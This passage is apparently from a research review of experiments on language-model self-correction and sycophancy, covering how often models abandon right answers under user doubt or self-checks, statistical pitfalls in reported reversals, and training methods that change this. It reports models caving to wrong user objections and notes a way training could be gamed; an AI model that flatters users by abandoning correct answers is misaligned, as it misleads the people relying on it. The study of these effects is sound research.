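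Lee ran most of the steering tests without letting the models reason, which may have made the trade-off look worse than it is. Lee also trained a classifier on the models' internal states to predict which wrong answers they would change, then tested whether it could predict which right answers they would abandon. The classifier improved on predictions based on the model's confidence alone when replies were short, but not when they were long. Abandoning a right answer and correcting a wrong one may therefore have less in common once a model can finish its reasoning.

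Training against sycophancy can have a similar drawback. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on four sets of questions. When a model answered correctly, they suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?", and when it answered incorrectly, they gave it a reference note that supported the right answer. They then used DPO to train each model to keep its right answers under pressure.

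After this training, the Llama and Gemma models gave in to pressure less often on every set of questions. But in 9 of those 12 cases, they also accepted good evidence less often in at least one of the two ways Ma and colleagues presented it. Some of these declines were tiny. The largest was on a fact-checking task, where Llama 3.1 8B's rate of accepting a correct reference note fell by 53.7 points, while its rate of giving in to pressure fell by 32.9 points.

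The same kind of training had the opposite effect on Qwen3-8B, which gave in more often on all four sets, by 4.5 to 17.4 points. Before the training, it gave in 17.1% of the time on average, while the other models gave in between 50% and 74% of the time.

The trade-off doesn't always occur. On questions about little-known people and places, the same training made Llama 3.1 8B much firmer and more likely to accept evidence. Training it on the two skills together improved both on three of the four question sets, much as mixed training had helped in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

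Ma and colleagues think the two behaviours are hard to separate because they use many of the same parts of the model. Of the 50 neurons most involved in each behaviour on TruthfulQA, between 32 and 45 were the same. But they identified these neurons by comparing conversations with and without a follow-up message, so some of the overlap may reflect how a model handles any reply from the user, whether it contains pressure or evidence.

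A prompt to reflect didn't solve the problem either. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) showed four open models the answers of six simulated peers and let them revise their own. When all the peers were wrong, the models abandoned 63.9% of their right answers. When all the peers were right, the models corrected 52.7% of their wrong ones. When the researchers then told the models to reflect on the whole conversation and keep or change their latest answer, the share of right answers abandoned fell to 41.2%, but the share of wrong answers corrected also fell, to 33.4%.

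The reflection prompt mostly returned models to their original answers. It undid 47.9% of the harmful changes and 29.8% of the helpful ones, so it was somewhat selective, but the harmful changes were on questions the models had originally got right, which were probably easier. The prompt therefore raised accuracy when the group was wrong and lowered it when the group was right. A model that sees only its peers' answers has little basis for telling whether the group is right.

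## How many reported reversals survive scrutiny of the measurement?

Only three of the reported reversals have good evidence for both the gain and the loss, and none of those three involves ordinary critique and revision. In the others, at least one of the two changes may be due to chance, the wording, the scoring or the choice of comparison.

### When is a change in accuracy more than noise?

When a model answers the same questions twice, most answers stay right or stay wrong, and these don't show whether the self-check helped on balance. McNemar's test, which Stav and colleagues used for their accuracy results, counts only the answers that changed between right and wrong. If the self-check has no net effect, each change is equally likely to go either way. The test's p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one. By convention,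 a result is statistically significant if the p-value is below 5%.

The self-check fixed 51 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 400 answers on multiple-choice BBEH and spoiled 53, a net loss of half a point. A split at least that uneven happens about 92% of the time in 104 fair coin tosses, so this result is no evidence of harm. The loss would have been statistically significant at about 5.5 points, with 41 answers fixed and 63 spoiled. But the result doesn't rule out harm, since the 95% interval runs from a loss of 5.5 points to a gain of 4.5.

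The test needs both counts, which is one reason to run the paired audit that Reitich recommends. Without them, even a well-known result can be hard to judge. In Huang and colleagues' 2023 experiment, GPT-4 fell from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183. If it fixed no wrong answers and spoiled 8 right ones, the p-value is 0.8%. If it fixed 9 and spoiled 17, the p-value is 17%. If it made the same four corrections as in the runs that used the known answers, it spoiled 12, and the p-value is 8%. So this drop may be noise, although GPT-3.5's loss of nearly 38 points on CommonSenseQA is too large to be noise.

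Small effects take a lot of questions to detect. Suppose a self-check spoils 4% of all answers and fixes 2%, for a true net loss of 2 points. On *N* questions, the expected net loss is 0.02*N* answers, and chance makes the actual number vary with a standard deviation of about √(0.06*N*). For an 80% chance of a significant result, the expected loss must be about 2.8 standard deviations (1.96 to reach the 5% threshold, plus 0.84 so that 80% of experiments land beyond it). Therefore:

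0.02*N* = 2.8 × √(0.06*N*), which gives *N* ≈ 1,175

With 200 questions, only about 12 answers would change, and at least 10 of those would have to change in the same direction for the result to be statistically significant. A true loss of 2 points would produce a significant result less than a fifth of the time.

Halving the net loss quadruples the number of questions needed to show that it is statistically significant, and the number also rises when a model revises more answers. Yang and colleagues found that GLM4-9B lost 1.2 points on GSM8K, with about 14.5% of its answers changing from right to wrong or from wrong to right. That loss would be significant only with nearly 4,000 questions, about three times as many as the GSM8K test set contains.

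### Why the two models need a direct comparison

If one model's gain is significant and another model's loss isn't, it's tempting to conclude that the self-check affects them differently. But that doesn't follow. On multiple-choice BBEH, DeepSeek V3.1 gained 3.75 points, which was significant, and Mistral Large lost 1.25, which wasn't. The gap between them is 5 points, with a standard error of about 2.7, so its p-value is about 6%. The data don't quite establish that the self-check affected the two models' accuracy differently at all. (This calculation treats the two changes as independent. A comparison question by question could be more precise.)

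Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, warn against comparing models by checking whether each one's result is significant. They recommend testing the difference directly on questions both models answered.

To show a reversal, a study has to find that one model's change is reliably above zero and the other's is reliably below it. A significant difference between the two changes isn't enough, because both models may have gained, one more than the other. In Lee's test with science questions, the difference between Qwen3-4B's gain and OLMo-2-7B's small loss has a p-value of about 0.01. But OLMo's loss may be noise, so the challenge may have helped both models.

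Searching through many results makes false reversals more likely. Stav and colleagues' experiment has 35 combinations of model and measure. If self-checking had no effect on any of them, about one would still show a significant loss by chance. Haiku's loss at Codenames stands out partly because it is the worst of the 35, so the test needs to be repeated on new games.

### Gains and losses that come from scoring

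Scoring programs usually mark a reply wrong if they can't find an answer in it. If a model's first reply is cut off at the length limit before it gives an answer and its second isn't, the self-check appears to fix an error. If only the second is cut off, the self-check appears to turn a right answer into a wrong one.

Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters by splitting each change in accuracy into three parts: changes among answers the program could read both times, right answers that became readable only after revision, and right answers that became unreadable. With their first prompts, revised replies often hit the length limit before stating an answer, and self-checking looked harmful. After they clarified the prompts and allowed longer replies, most of the remaining unreadable replies were first answers, and self-checking looked helpful for the same models on the same tasks.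 The part from answers readable both times stayed small throughout.

An answer that becomes readable may also have changed, so Chen and colleagues kept the models' reasoning and forced each reply to end in a valid letter or number. Across 14 combinations of model and task, this closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total change and the part from readable answers. Format therefore explains most, but not all, of the apparent effect in a typical case. Some of the gap remained in the two cases with the largest effects.

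The same problem could create a reversal between two models that differ only in how well they follow the answer format. Chen and colleagues found that models with 4 to 12 billion parameters rarely changed readable answers, while those with 0.8 and 2 billion changed them much more often, and often for the worse. Two much larger models showed no net change in readable answers on any task, despite apparent gains of up to 27.5 points. The result for these two models is tentative because many of their replies were unreadable.

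A gain can also come from answering again rather than from checking. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that small models gained 2.45% on average in a control where they simply retried. The paper attributes some of this gain to incidental changes, especially on multiple-choice and two-option questions, where learning that an answer is wrong rules out an option and, if there are only two, reveals the correct answer.

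### One model, eight prompts

Changing the prompt can matter more than changing the model. In *When to Rethink*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested eight self-check prompts on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that reads images. Each prompt had the model judge its answer and try again if it judged the answer wrong. On questions about pictures of tables, the model scored 52.8% without a self-check and between 55.0% and 57.0% with the five prompts that asked directly for a verdict. The other three prompts had the model write and answer its own checking questions first, and it scored 53.7% with one question, 52.1% with two and 51.4% with three.

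The same model on the same task gained 4.2 points or lost 1.3, depending on the prompt. The loss may be noise, and all eight prompts helped on the two other sets of questions. But the spread of 5.6 points is as wide as many of the reported gaps between models. If one team used the best prompt and another used the worst, they could report a reversal even if their models were identical.

These figures need some caution because at least one set of results may be mislabelled. Zhu and colleagues also trained the model to judge its answers, and their single-prompt results for what appear to be the trained versions match the untrained results to two decimal places.

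### The user's words and the form of the answer

Experiments in which users doubt a model's answer have similar problems. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 conversations with eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They compared each conversation with a copy that left out the user's doubt and only asked for the answer again. Some models change their answers even without the doubt. Haiku 4.5 did so about 26% of the time on the longest arithmetic problems, and counting changed answers without this comparison would have mistaken those changes for effects of the user's doubt.

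Huang and Zhang ranked ten of the models by how far the user moved them on 240 moral questions. The ranking for users who stated the opposite opinion was almost unrelated to the ranking for users who only disputed the answer, with an average rank correlation of −0.01. GPT-5 mini moved by 38.1 points when the user was "fairly confident" of the opposite view but by only 4.7 after "I don't think your answer is right." Haiku 4.5 moved by 13.1 and 21.7 points respectively, so which of the two models looks more easily swayed depends on the user's words.

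Those results came from free replies that ended in a verdict. When the models had to answer yes or no, the correlation between the two rankings rose to 0.65. Part of that rise was an artefact, because pressure made models lean towards "no" whether they were asked if an action was wrong or if it was acceptable. The correlation was 0.34 using only the phrasing that this lean can't inflate.

SycEval, a benchmark that compares objections made before and after a model answers, reported that early objections led models to follow the user more often. But the early objections always named an answer, while the milder late ones didn't. When Gupta and colleagues added late objections that named an answer, naming alone raised the share of replies that followed the user by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. With an answer named in both kinds of objection, early objections led models to follow the user less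 often than late ones in three of five tests.

The second problem was the position of a formatting instruction. Gupta and colleagues took the instruction to reply with only a letter out of the user's objection and put it in the original question. On 36 questions that both models had answered correctly, this change raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-3B abandoned its answer after the objection by 19.0 points and lowered the rate for Qwen3-4B by 7.8 points. The difference between the models has a p-value of 0.6%.

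The strength of the evidence for this result depends on how many tests are counted. If none of the 41 tested effects existed, about two tests would still be significant by chance. A Holm correction accounts for this by requiring smaller p-values when there are more tests. The result stays significant when the correction covers Gupta and colleagues' six main tests, but not when it covers all 41. A second experiment, with free-form answers, gives the result some support. Moving an instruction without changing its wording lowered surrender by 5.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and made no meaningful difference for Qwen3-4B.

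### A hint that disappeared

Small pilots can suggest patterns that larger tests don't confirm. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* tested whether models resist corrections to their own drafts. A program confirmed that each draft broke a rule and that a proposed edit fixed it. The model that wrote the draft and a model from another family then each accepted or rejected the edit.

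In a pilot with 27 drafts, only the author rejected the edit in 6 cases, and only the other model did in 4. This hinted that models are harsher on their own work, but a 6 to 4 split has a p-value of 0.75. With 85 drafts from four model families, the split was 9 to 10.

The larger test also produced an apparent reversal between families, but most of it came from differences in how often the comparison models rejected edits. GPT-4o mini rejected good edits to its own drafts 4.9 percentage points more often than its comparison models did, while Llama 3.3 70B rejected them 28.2 points less often. Llama's result was statistically significant, though it rested on only 13 drafts. All four families rejected edits to their own drafts at nearly the same rate, between 13.7% and 17.5%, while the comparison models' rates ranged from 8.8% to 43.6%.

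### Which reversals hold up?

The strongest case comes from Huang and Zhang's arithmetic problems, where a model tracks a changing number through many steps and decides whether it ends above or below a threshold. When the user said they were fairly confident of the opposite answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers 51.1 percentage points more often than right ones (95% interval 35.4 to 64.8), while Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones (7.5 to 24.7). At a baseline accuracy of 50%, these rates would raise Sonnet's accuracy and lower Haiku's. Sonnet often recomputed the answer in writing, while Haiku usually changed its answer without showing any work. Stating an opinion goes beyond a bare challenge, but with only two possible answers, disputing one implies the other.

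Jiang and colleagues' trivia test, in which models chose the best of their own four answers, is also convincing. Llama 2 70B gained 3.2 points and Llama 2 7B lost 16.9, and both changes were significant. The scoring treated unreadable choices as the worst answer, but nearly half of the 7B model's choices would have to be unreadable to explain its whole loss.

In the third case, which used TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5 7B's verdicts on its own answers tended to favour the right ones, while TinyLlama's favoured the wrong ones. Each model's scores barely changed when Phalod tried a second wording.

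The table grades the main reversals. "Suggestive" means that one change is well established, or that both could be real but the evidence is incomplete.

| Grade | Models and test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Well supported | Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, user disagrees on arithmetic | Both intervals exclude zero, in opposite directions |
| Well supported | Llama 2 70B and 7B, choosing among trivia answers | Both changes significant; scoring unlikely to explain the loss |
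| Well supported | Qwen2.5 7B and TinyLlama, verdicts on TruthfulQA | Opposite directions under two wordings |
| Suggestive | Mistral 7B and GPT-4 Turbo, told to find problems | Both changes exceed four points, but counts are missing and neutral wording removes the reversal |
| Suggestive | GPT-5.2 and three other models, "Are you sure?" | The loss is certain; none of the gains is significant |
| Suggestive | Gemini Flash Lite and Haiku 4.5, Codenames | The gain is significant; the loss is borderline and the worst of 35 results |
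| Suggestive | Qwen3-4B and OLMo-2-7B, challenged on science questions | The models differ, but OLMo's loss may be noise |
| Suggestive | Olmo 3.1 32B and Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | The loss is large; the gain is small and the procedure varied between models |
| Suggestive | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | The loss is significant only if the test used about 800 questions or more |
| Suggestive | o3-mini and GPT-5, repeated self-correction | A loss of 1.8 points may be chance unless the test was large |
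| Unsupported | DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Large, multiple-choice BBEH | Neither the loss nor the difference is significant |
| Unsupported | Qwen-Max and GPT-4 Turbo, MMLU | Neither change is significant (about 9 fixed and 3 spoiled; 39 and 49) |
| Unsupported | Llama 3 70B and GLM4-9B, GSM8K | GLM4-9B's loss is well within chance |
| Unsupported | GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, science questions | GPT-4.1's loss may be noise, and Gemini has no established gain |

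The evidence that models differ in how often they abandon right answers is much firmer. Chance can't explain the gap in this rate between GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen-Max on MMLU, or between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 after "Are you sure?", even where the net effect on accuracy is uncertain.

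## Which differences in training could explain the reversals?

Differences in training can produce a reversal, but no experiment has identified the particular cause of a reversal between two commercial models. The clearest demonstration comes from Yang and colleagues, who fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on yes-or-no questions. One copy learned from a mixture of kept and replaced answers, and the other only from replaced ones. If both copies started at the 62.4% accuracy reported for the mixture, their results imply that a self-check would raise the first copy's accuracy by 11.6 percentage points and lower the second's by 24.4.

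Nobody would release a model trained only to replace its answers, so such training doesn't explain any reversal between real models. A training difference can explain a reversal only if it changes a model's baseline accuracy, correction rate or corruption rate. There is some evidence for five candidate differences. Some of it comes from interventions, in which researchers changed the training and measured what happened. The rest comes from comparisons of models that already differed, so any other difference between the models could be responsible.

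### Checking habits from before reinforcement learning

Some models check their work before anyone trains them to reason. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained the base models Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with identical reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models played poorly at first. After 250 training steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

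Before reinforcement learning, Qwen verified its results and backtracked from failed attempts much more often than Llama. It also set more subgoals and more often worked backwards from the target. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does in some of its successful attempts, so a model that never backtracks can't be rewarded for backtracking.

Gandhi and colleagues tested whether these habits mattered by fine-tuning Llama on Countdown attempts that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display them. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. It did just as well when all the example solutions were wrong, as long as they showed the habits. Examples with empty reasoning, or with meaningless filler of the same length, left it at 30–35%. So the improvement didn't come from seeing right answers or from writing longer replies.

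The habits could also come from pretraining. The researchers sorted mathematical web pages by whether they contained checking, backtracking and the other behaviours, then had a Qwen model rewrite both groups in the same format. They continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens from one group or the other. After reinforcement learning, the version trained on pages with these behaviours performed about as well as Qwen, and the other version improved little.

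These experiments are interventions, so they give good evidence that early habits affect what reinforcement learning achieves. But the outcome they measured was a score in a number game. Nobody prompted the models to check a finished answer or counted how often they abandoned a right one. A model that already checks by habit might make better use of such a prompt, or it might have fewer errors left to find.

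Comparisons between model families don't settle which difference in training explains the reversals. Under Yang and colleagues' self-check, both sizes of Llama 3 changed their answers more often than both sizes of Qwen2.5, although the small Qwen2.5 model checked more in Countdown. Lu and colleagues also found almost no checking phrases in Qwen2.5's first answers. The habit of checking may depend on the task, since a failed attempt is easy to notice in Countdown.

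Larger models from the two families performed about equally well in a later test. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had each model write the first 100 tokens of a solution, used another model to insert an error, and then let the original model continue. They repeated this with openings written by a different model. The table shows the share of GSM8K maths problems answered correctly.

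| Model | No planted error | Error in its own reasoning | Error in another model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning model) | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |

QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, recovered well from errors in its own writing but poorly from errors in another model's. Silver and colleagues noticed that it often failed to start checking when the text wasn't in its usual style. A model's family is therefore only loosely connected to its checking ability, which can also depend on whose text it is reading. This test compared finished models, so it can't show which part of their training made R1 so much better.

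### Training examples without visible mistakes

Supervised fine-tuning mostly trains a model on polished answers. If none of the examples contains a mistake followed by a correction, the model gets no practice correcting mistakes.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contained a wrong statement, such as that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the model's own reply began with it, and the model had to continue. Tsui calls the difference a blind spot and defines it as

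1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when an error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 60% of the time when the error is the user's and 21% when it is the model's own has a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. These models could evidently correct many of the errors, because they did so when the errors came from the user.

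The training data fits this explanation. The typical example in five common fine-tuning datasets contained no words that might signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while the typical examples in two datasets written by reasoning models contained 30 and 170. Tsui then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 of these reasoning examples, and its blind spot fell by 76.0% on average. The model improved on maths problems even though more than 98% of the examples had nothing to do with maths.

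The fine-tuning experiment shows that examples of this kind can raise the correction rate for planted errors. Llama's original blind spot on grade-school maths was 97.1%, so it can have recovered from at most 2.9% of the errors in its own replies. After fine-tuning, it recovered from 36.3%. Since the blind spot is a ratio, it could also shrink because a model got worse at correcting users, but that can't fully explain the drop here.

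Adding the word "Wait" after the error did even more, reducing the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B went from 11.7% accuracy to 86.8%, slightly above the 84.3% it reached with reasoning on. The models could already correct these errors, and "Wait" triggered that ability.

However, every problem in the benchmark contained an error. A model that doubted everything it wrote would do well on the benchmark but badly on right answers, as happened to the copy of Llama 2 that learned only to replace its answers. Tsui doesn't report what "Wait" does to right answers. The effect is also much smaller for errors that models make naturally. When Tsui presented these errors as the user's, models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

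On the easiest questions, the blind spot was 18% for Qwen2.5-7B and 83% for Llama 3.1 8B. In a critique-and-revise check, the first answer appears in the conversation as the model's own, so a model with a large blind spot might leave errors that another model would fix. This could explain why self-checking doesn't help some models, but not why it harms others.

### Does the label on the text matter more than the training?

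A chat model receives each message with a label marking it as from the user, the assistant, a tool or the system. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) changed only the label on a wrong claim. The claim, such as "5 × 16 = 96", first appeared in the model's own reasoning. They then told the model to audit its reasoning, either leaving the claim only there or first repeating it as a user's message, a calculator's result or a stored memory.

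The experiment covered nine models in 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems each. In 10 of the 12, at least one outside label significantly raised the rate at which the model explicitly rejected the claim, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B never rejected the wrong claims in its own maths reasoning, but it rejected 86.7% of those that reappeared as memories.

Repetition alone doesn't explain the increase. Copying the claim into Qwen2.5-72B's reasoning a second time raised the rejection rate by only 6.7 points. After a general warning that its earlier thoughts might contain errors, Qwen rejected only 3.3% of the claims, compared with 16.7% after the ordinary instruction to audit.

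But the final answers hardly improved. The models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim, and Chen and colleagues had counted those cases as failures to correct. Final accuracy changed by at most 17 percentage points in either direction, and none of the changes was statistically significant. With 30 problems, 17 points is only five answers, so the test could easily have missed a useful improvement. It still shows that scoring what models write about their errors can give a very different result from scoring their answers.

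Chen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning causes the effect, because it rewards models for responding to users and tools but rarely for disputing their own reasoning. They didn't train any models, so this remains an interpretation, but they did establish the effect of the label by intervention. The label matters for self-checks because some systems leave the first answer under the assistant's label and others paste it into a new user message, so two teams could use the same wording and still give their models different tests.

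### Preference training and surrender

Preference training could make models give up right answers if the people or AIs judging their replies favour agreement with the user. If a user wrongly objects to an answer, for example, a judge might compare a reply that apologises and changes the answer with one that politely keeps it. A judge who checks the facts will pick the reply that keeps the answer, but other judges may prefer the apology.

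Even a slight preference can have a large effect, because training pushes the model towards whatever the judges pick more often. RLHF and DPO normally include a setting, β, that limits how far the model can move from its starting point. In the idealised mathematics behind both methods, training multiplies the odds of the apology by r^(1/β), where r is the judges' odds of preferring it.

If judges prefer the apology 60% of the time, the odds in its favour are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. With β at 0.1, a common value, training multiplies the model's odds of apologising by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that apologised 10% of the time before training would then do so about 86% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real training stops well short of this limit, but the example shows how a mild bias in the judges could make a model apologise much more often.

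The same training method can produce the opposite habit if the judges know who is right. Two developers could therefore use it and produce models that respond very differently to doubt, only because their judges had different instructions or different amounts of time to check.

The best evidence that preference data can change how readily models surrender is Ma and colleagues' DPO experiment, which made the Llama and Gemma models firmer under pressure but Qwen3-8B less firm. The experiment was an intervention, but it used training meant to reduce surrender, so it doesn't show that ordinary preference training caused the surrender in the first place. The Qwen result also suggests that the effect of such data is hard to predict from its purpose.

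Other evidence is only correlational. All ten models in Laban and colleagues' 2023 experiment became less accurate when challenged, and most chat models of that time had gone through some form of preference training. But they had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, which could teach a model to give in when challenged. In ordinary conversations, users probably object more often when the assistant is wrong, so example dialogues may contain many cases where the assistant rightly apologizes and few where it rightly keeps its answer. Chen and colleagues cite a finding by Pan and colleagues that most instruction-tuned models give more weight to a user's assertion than to the assistant's, but either stage of training could have caused this.

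A general tendency to agree also doesn't explain some of the results. GPT-5.2 changed its answer far more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 after "Are you sure?", but far less often after "You are wrong!" If preference training had simply made one model more agreeable, that model should have changed its answer more often after both prompts. Preference data could still explain the reversal if it contained different kinds of challenges for each model, but outsiders can't check that.

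Tsui proposes that preference training may also lower the correction rate, because judges prefer polished answers to ones that contain a mistake and a correction. This is plausible, but the fine-tuning experiment changed only the example answers, so it didn't test the effect of preference training.

### Reasoning models that have already checked

If a reasoning model has already checked its answer, another check has fewer errors to find, and the remaining errors are ones the model has already missed.

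Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often the built-in checks change anything. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems and located every point where a model reached a possible final answer. More than 90% of the reasoning between one possible answer and the next left the answer unchanged. Usually less than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. Everything after the first possible answer used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

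*Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found much the same for checks of intermediate steps. Between 85% and 95% of these checks confirmed the earlier result. The researchers built a system that looked up how similar earlier checks had turned out and told the model to skip new ones that seemed unnecessary. This reduced token use by up to 20.3% while keeping accuracy about the same.

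A model that is right 80% of the time should confirm its answer in about 80% of checks, so a high rate of confirmation doesn't mean the checks are bad. The built-in checks also had some value. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at what appeared to be its first possible answer, its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%.

Kang and colleagues also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The training improved the models' first candidate answers but barely improved their revisions. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the accuracy of the first candidate answer rose by 7.7 points, while the contribution of later checks rose by 0.1 points. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3 points.

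Reasoning training can turn the gain from a prompted self-check into a loss, even if the model also gets better at keeping right answers. Suppose a model starts at 70% accuracy, and a self-check fixes 40% of its errors but changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones. The self-check raises accuracy by 8.5 points. Now suppose reasoning training raises the starting accuracy to 90%, and the self-check fixes 10% of the remaining errors but changes 2% of the right answers to wrong ones. It then lowers accuracy by 0.8 points. The reversal comes partly from the higher starting accuracy and partly from the lower correction rate, which would also be expected if strong models make deeper errors.

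Kang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on corrections didn't make two models better at correcting their answers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on solutions to the same problems, varying the share that contained a successful correction from 0% to 100%. Regardless of the share, Llama's chance of following a wrong answer with a right one stayed between 5.0% and 5.9%, and Qwen's stayed between 3.6% and 4.6%.

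Tsui made a different comparison, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Tsui's fine-tuning result. All of Kang and colleagues' training sets, even the one without corrections, came from a reasoning model and contained many checks. Tsui compared a model trained on such material with one that wasn't. Tsui also planted the errors, while Kang and colleagues' models had to find their own errors on harder problems. Both results would make sense if reasoning examples teach a model to look back at its work but don't teach it to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

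### Do prompted checks help reasoning models less?

If reasoning models had already caught every error they could find, a prompted check should help them less than it helps other models. Two experiments found no clear difference in how much the two groups benefited, though neither tested a pure self-check.

In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) had eight models write trick questions for a psychological test. A valid question needed an obvious but wrong answer and a single right answer, and it couldn't copy an existing test. When a question failed, the model had to explain why and try again. In 85.4% of the failed second attempts, the model repeated the same kind of mistake.

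The paper reports that reasoning models gained 3.6 points from reflection and other models gained 11.1. These figures can't be on the same scale as its overall gain of 21.1 points, because an overall average can't be higher than both group averages. Both groups gained about 21.6 points according to the scores the paper lists for each model. So its data support the claim that reasoning models had no advantage, but not its suggestion that they did worse.

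*More Yap Less Meaning* also found equal average gains for reasoning and instruction-tuned models, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Each model saw the correct answer to a question it had got wrong, wrote a hint that didn't reveal the answer, and tried again with the hint. Accuracy rose by 4.4% on average, not much more than from trying again without a hint. Longer hints tended to go with smaller gains.

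In both experiments, models revised only answers that had failed, so neither experiment could have detected models changing correct answers to wrong ones. Both also compared finished models that differ in much more than reasoning training.

The results so far suggest that reasoning training changes how much a prompted check can help, but they don't explain why some reasoning models abandon correct answers.

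### Rewarding the second answer

A more direct way to change self-checking is to train the model to revise its answers. In 2024, Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced SCoRe, which does this with reinforcement learning. The model answers a question and then tries again. Training rewards a correct second answer, with an extra reward if it improves on the first and a penalty if it is worse. An earlier stage keeps the model's first answers close to those it would give without this training. Otherwise the model could increase its reward by improving its first answer and never revising.

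Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, added an argument between the two answers. Their method, Self-Disagreement, starts from a model that can already answer some of the training questions. The model first answers a question. In a separate conversation, a copy of the model argues against that answer, whether or not it is right, and gives its own. The copy isn't told the correct answer. The original conversation then resumes, and the model must decide whether the opposing answer is correct before it gives its final answer.

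A program checks everything against the known answer. The model earns 1 point for a right first answer, 0.4 for a correct ruling, and 1 for a right final answer, or 2 if neither the first answer nor the opposing one was right. It loses 0.5 if it gives up a right answer or if it rejects a right objection and stays wrong. The table shows the total for the most important cases.

| Situation | Model's response | Reward |
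|---|---|---|
| First answer right, objection wrong | Rejects the objection and keeps its answer | 2.4 |
| First answer right, objection wrong | Accepts the objection and becomes wrong | 0.5 |
| First answer wrong, objection right | Accepts the objection and becomes right | 1.4 |
| First answer wrong, objection right | Rejects the objection and stays wrong | −0.5 |

The better response earns 1.9 points more in both situations, so the model is rewarded as much for accepting a good objection as for resisting a bad one. The copy that argues gets no reward. If it did, it might learn to make weak objections that are easy to judge.

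### What training on objections changed

Abbasloo and Cheng trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B this way. They also trained comparison versions on the same questions without the argument, rewarding one only for a right answer, another for revising well, and a third for judging its own answer before committing. They then presented every version with objections from 17 sources: 15 other models, the original untrained version, and the model itself.

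Ordinary training improved the models' first answers but hardly changed how often they gave in when challenged. Against eleven of the strongest challengers, the untrained Qwen gave up between 17% and 61% of its right answers, and the untrained Gemma between 25% and 83%. The comparison versions, which had ordinary training, stayed close to those rates. The rates for the versions trained on objections were lower than those of the comparison versions by an average of 25.3 percentage points for Qwen and 36.1 for Gemma.

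This is the strongest intervention of the five candidates. The versions share a starting model, training questions and grading method, so differences in pretraining can't explain the result. It also shows that making a model more accurate doesn't necessarily make it better at handling disagreement.

But the improvement had a cost, which appears in the results for all 17 challengers.

| Model | Keeps a right answer against a wrong objection: before | After | Accepts a right objection when wrong: before | After |
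|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.3% | 88.9% | 84.1% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 25.1% | 89.5% | 93.2% | 55.4% |

After training, both models were much more likely to keep their answers, including wrong ones. Whether they kept an answer also depended more on whether it was right. The odds that Qwen would keep its answer were 6.0 times as high when the answer was right as when it was wrong before training, and 9.1 times as high afterwards. Gemma's ratio rose from 4.6 to 10.6. A model that ignored every objection would keep right and wrong answers equally often and have a ratio of 1.

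Abbasloo and Cheng also tested whether making the original Gemma more reluctant to switch would produce the same result. Given the same first answers and objections, and switching just as rarely, the original model still scored 7.5 points lower against one outside challenger and 4.4 points lower against another.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on who is objecting, so the original and trained models could swap rank when the challenger changes. In disputes where only one side is right, the rates in the table imply that training helps Qwen if its own answer is right more than about 46% of the time, and Gemma if its answer is right more than about 37% of the time. A user who argues with a chatbot about school maths is often wrong, so the trained model would do better. If the challenger is an expert who objects only when something is wrong, the original model would do better because it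 gives in so easily.

### Which part of the training mattered?

Comparing versions of Qwen with different parts of the method removed helps narrow down the cause. Abbasloo and Cheng measured the share of all questions in this test on which each version gave up a right answer.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Right answers given up, as a share of all questions | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.3% | 62.8% |
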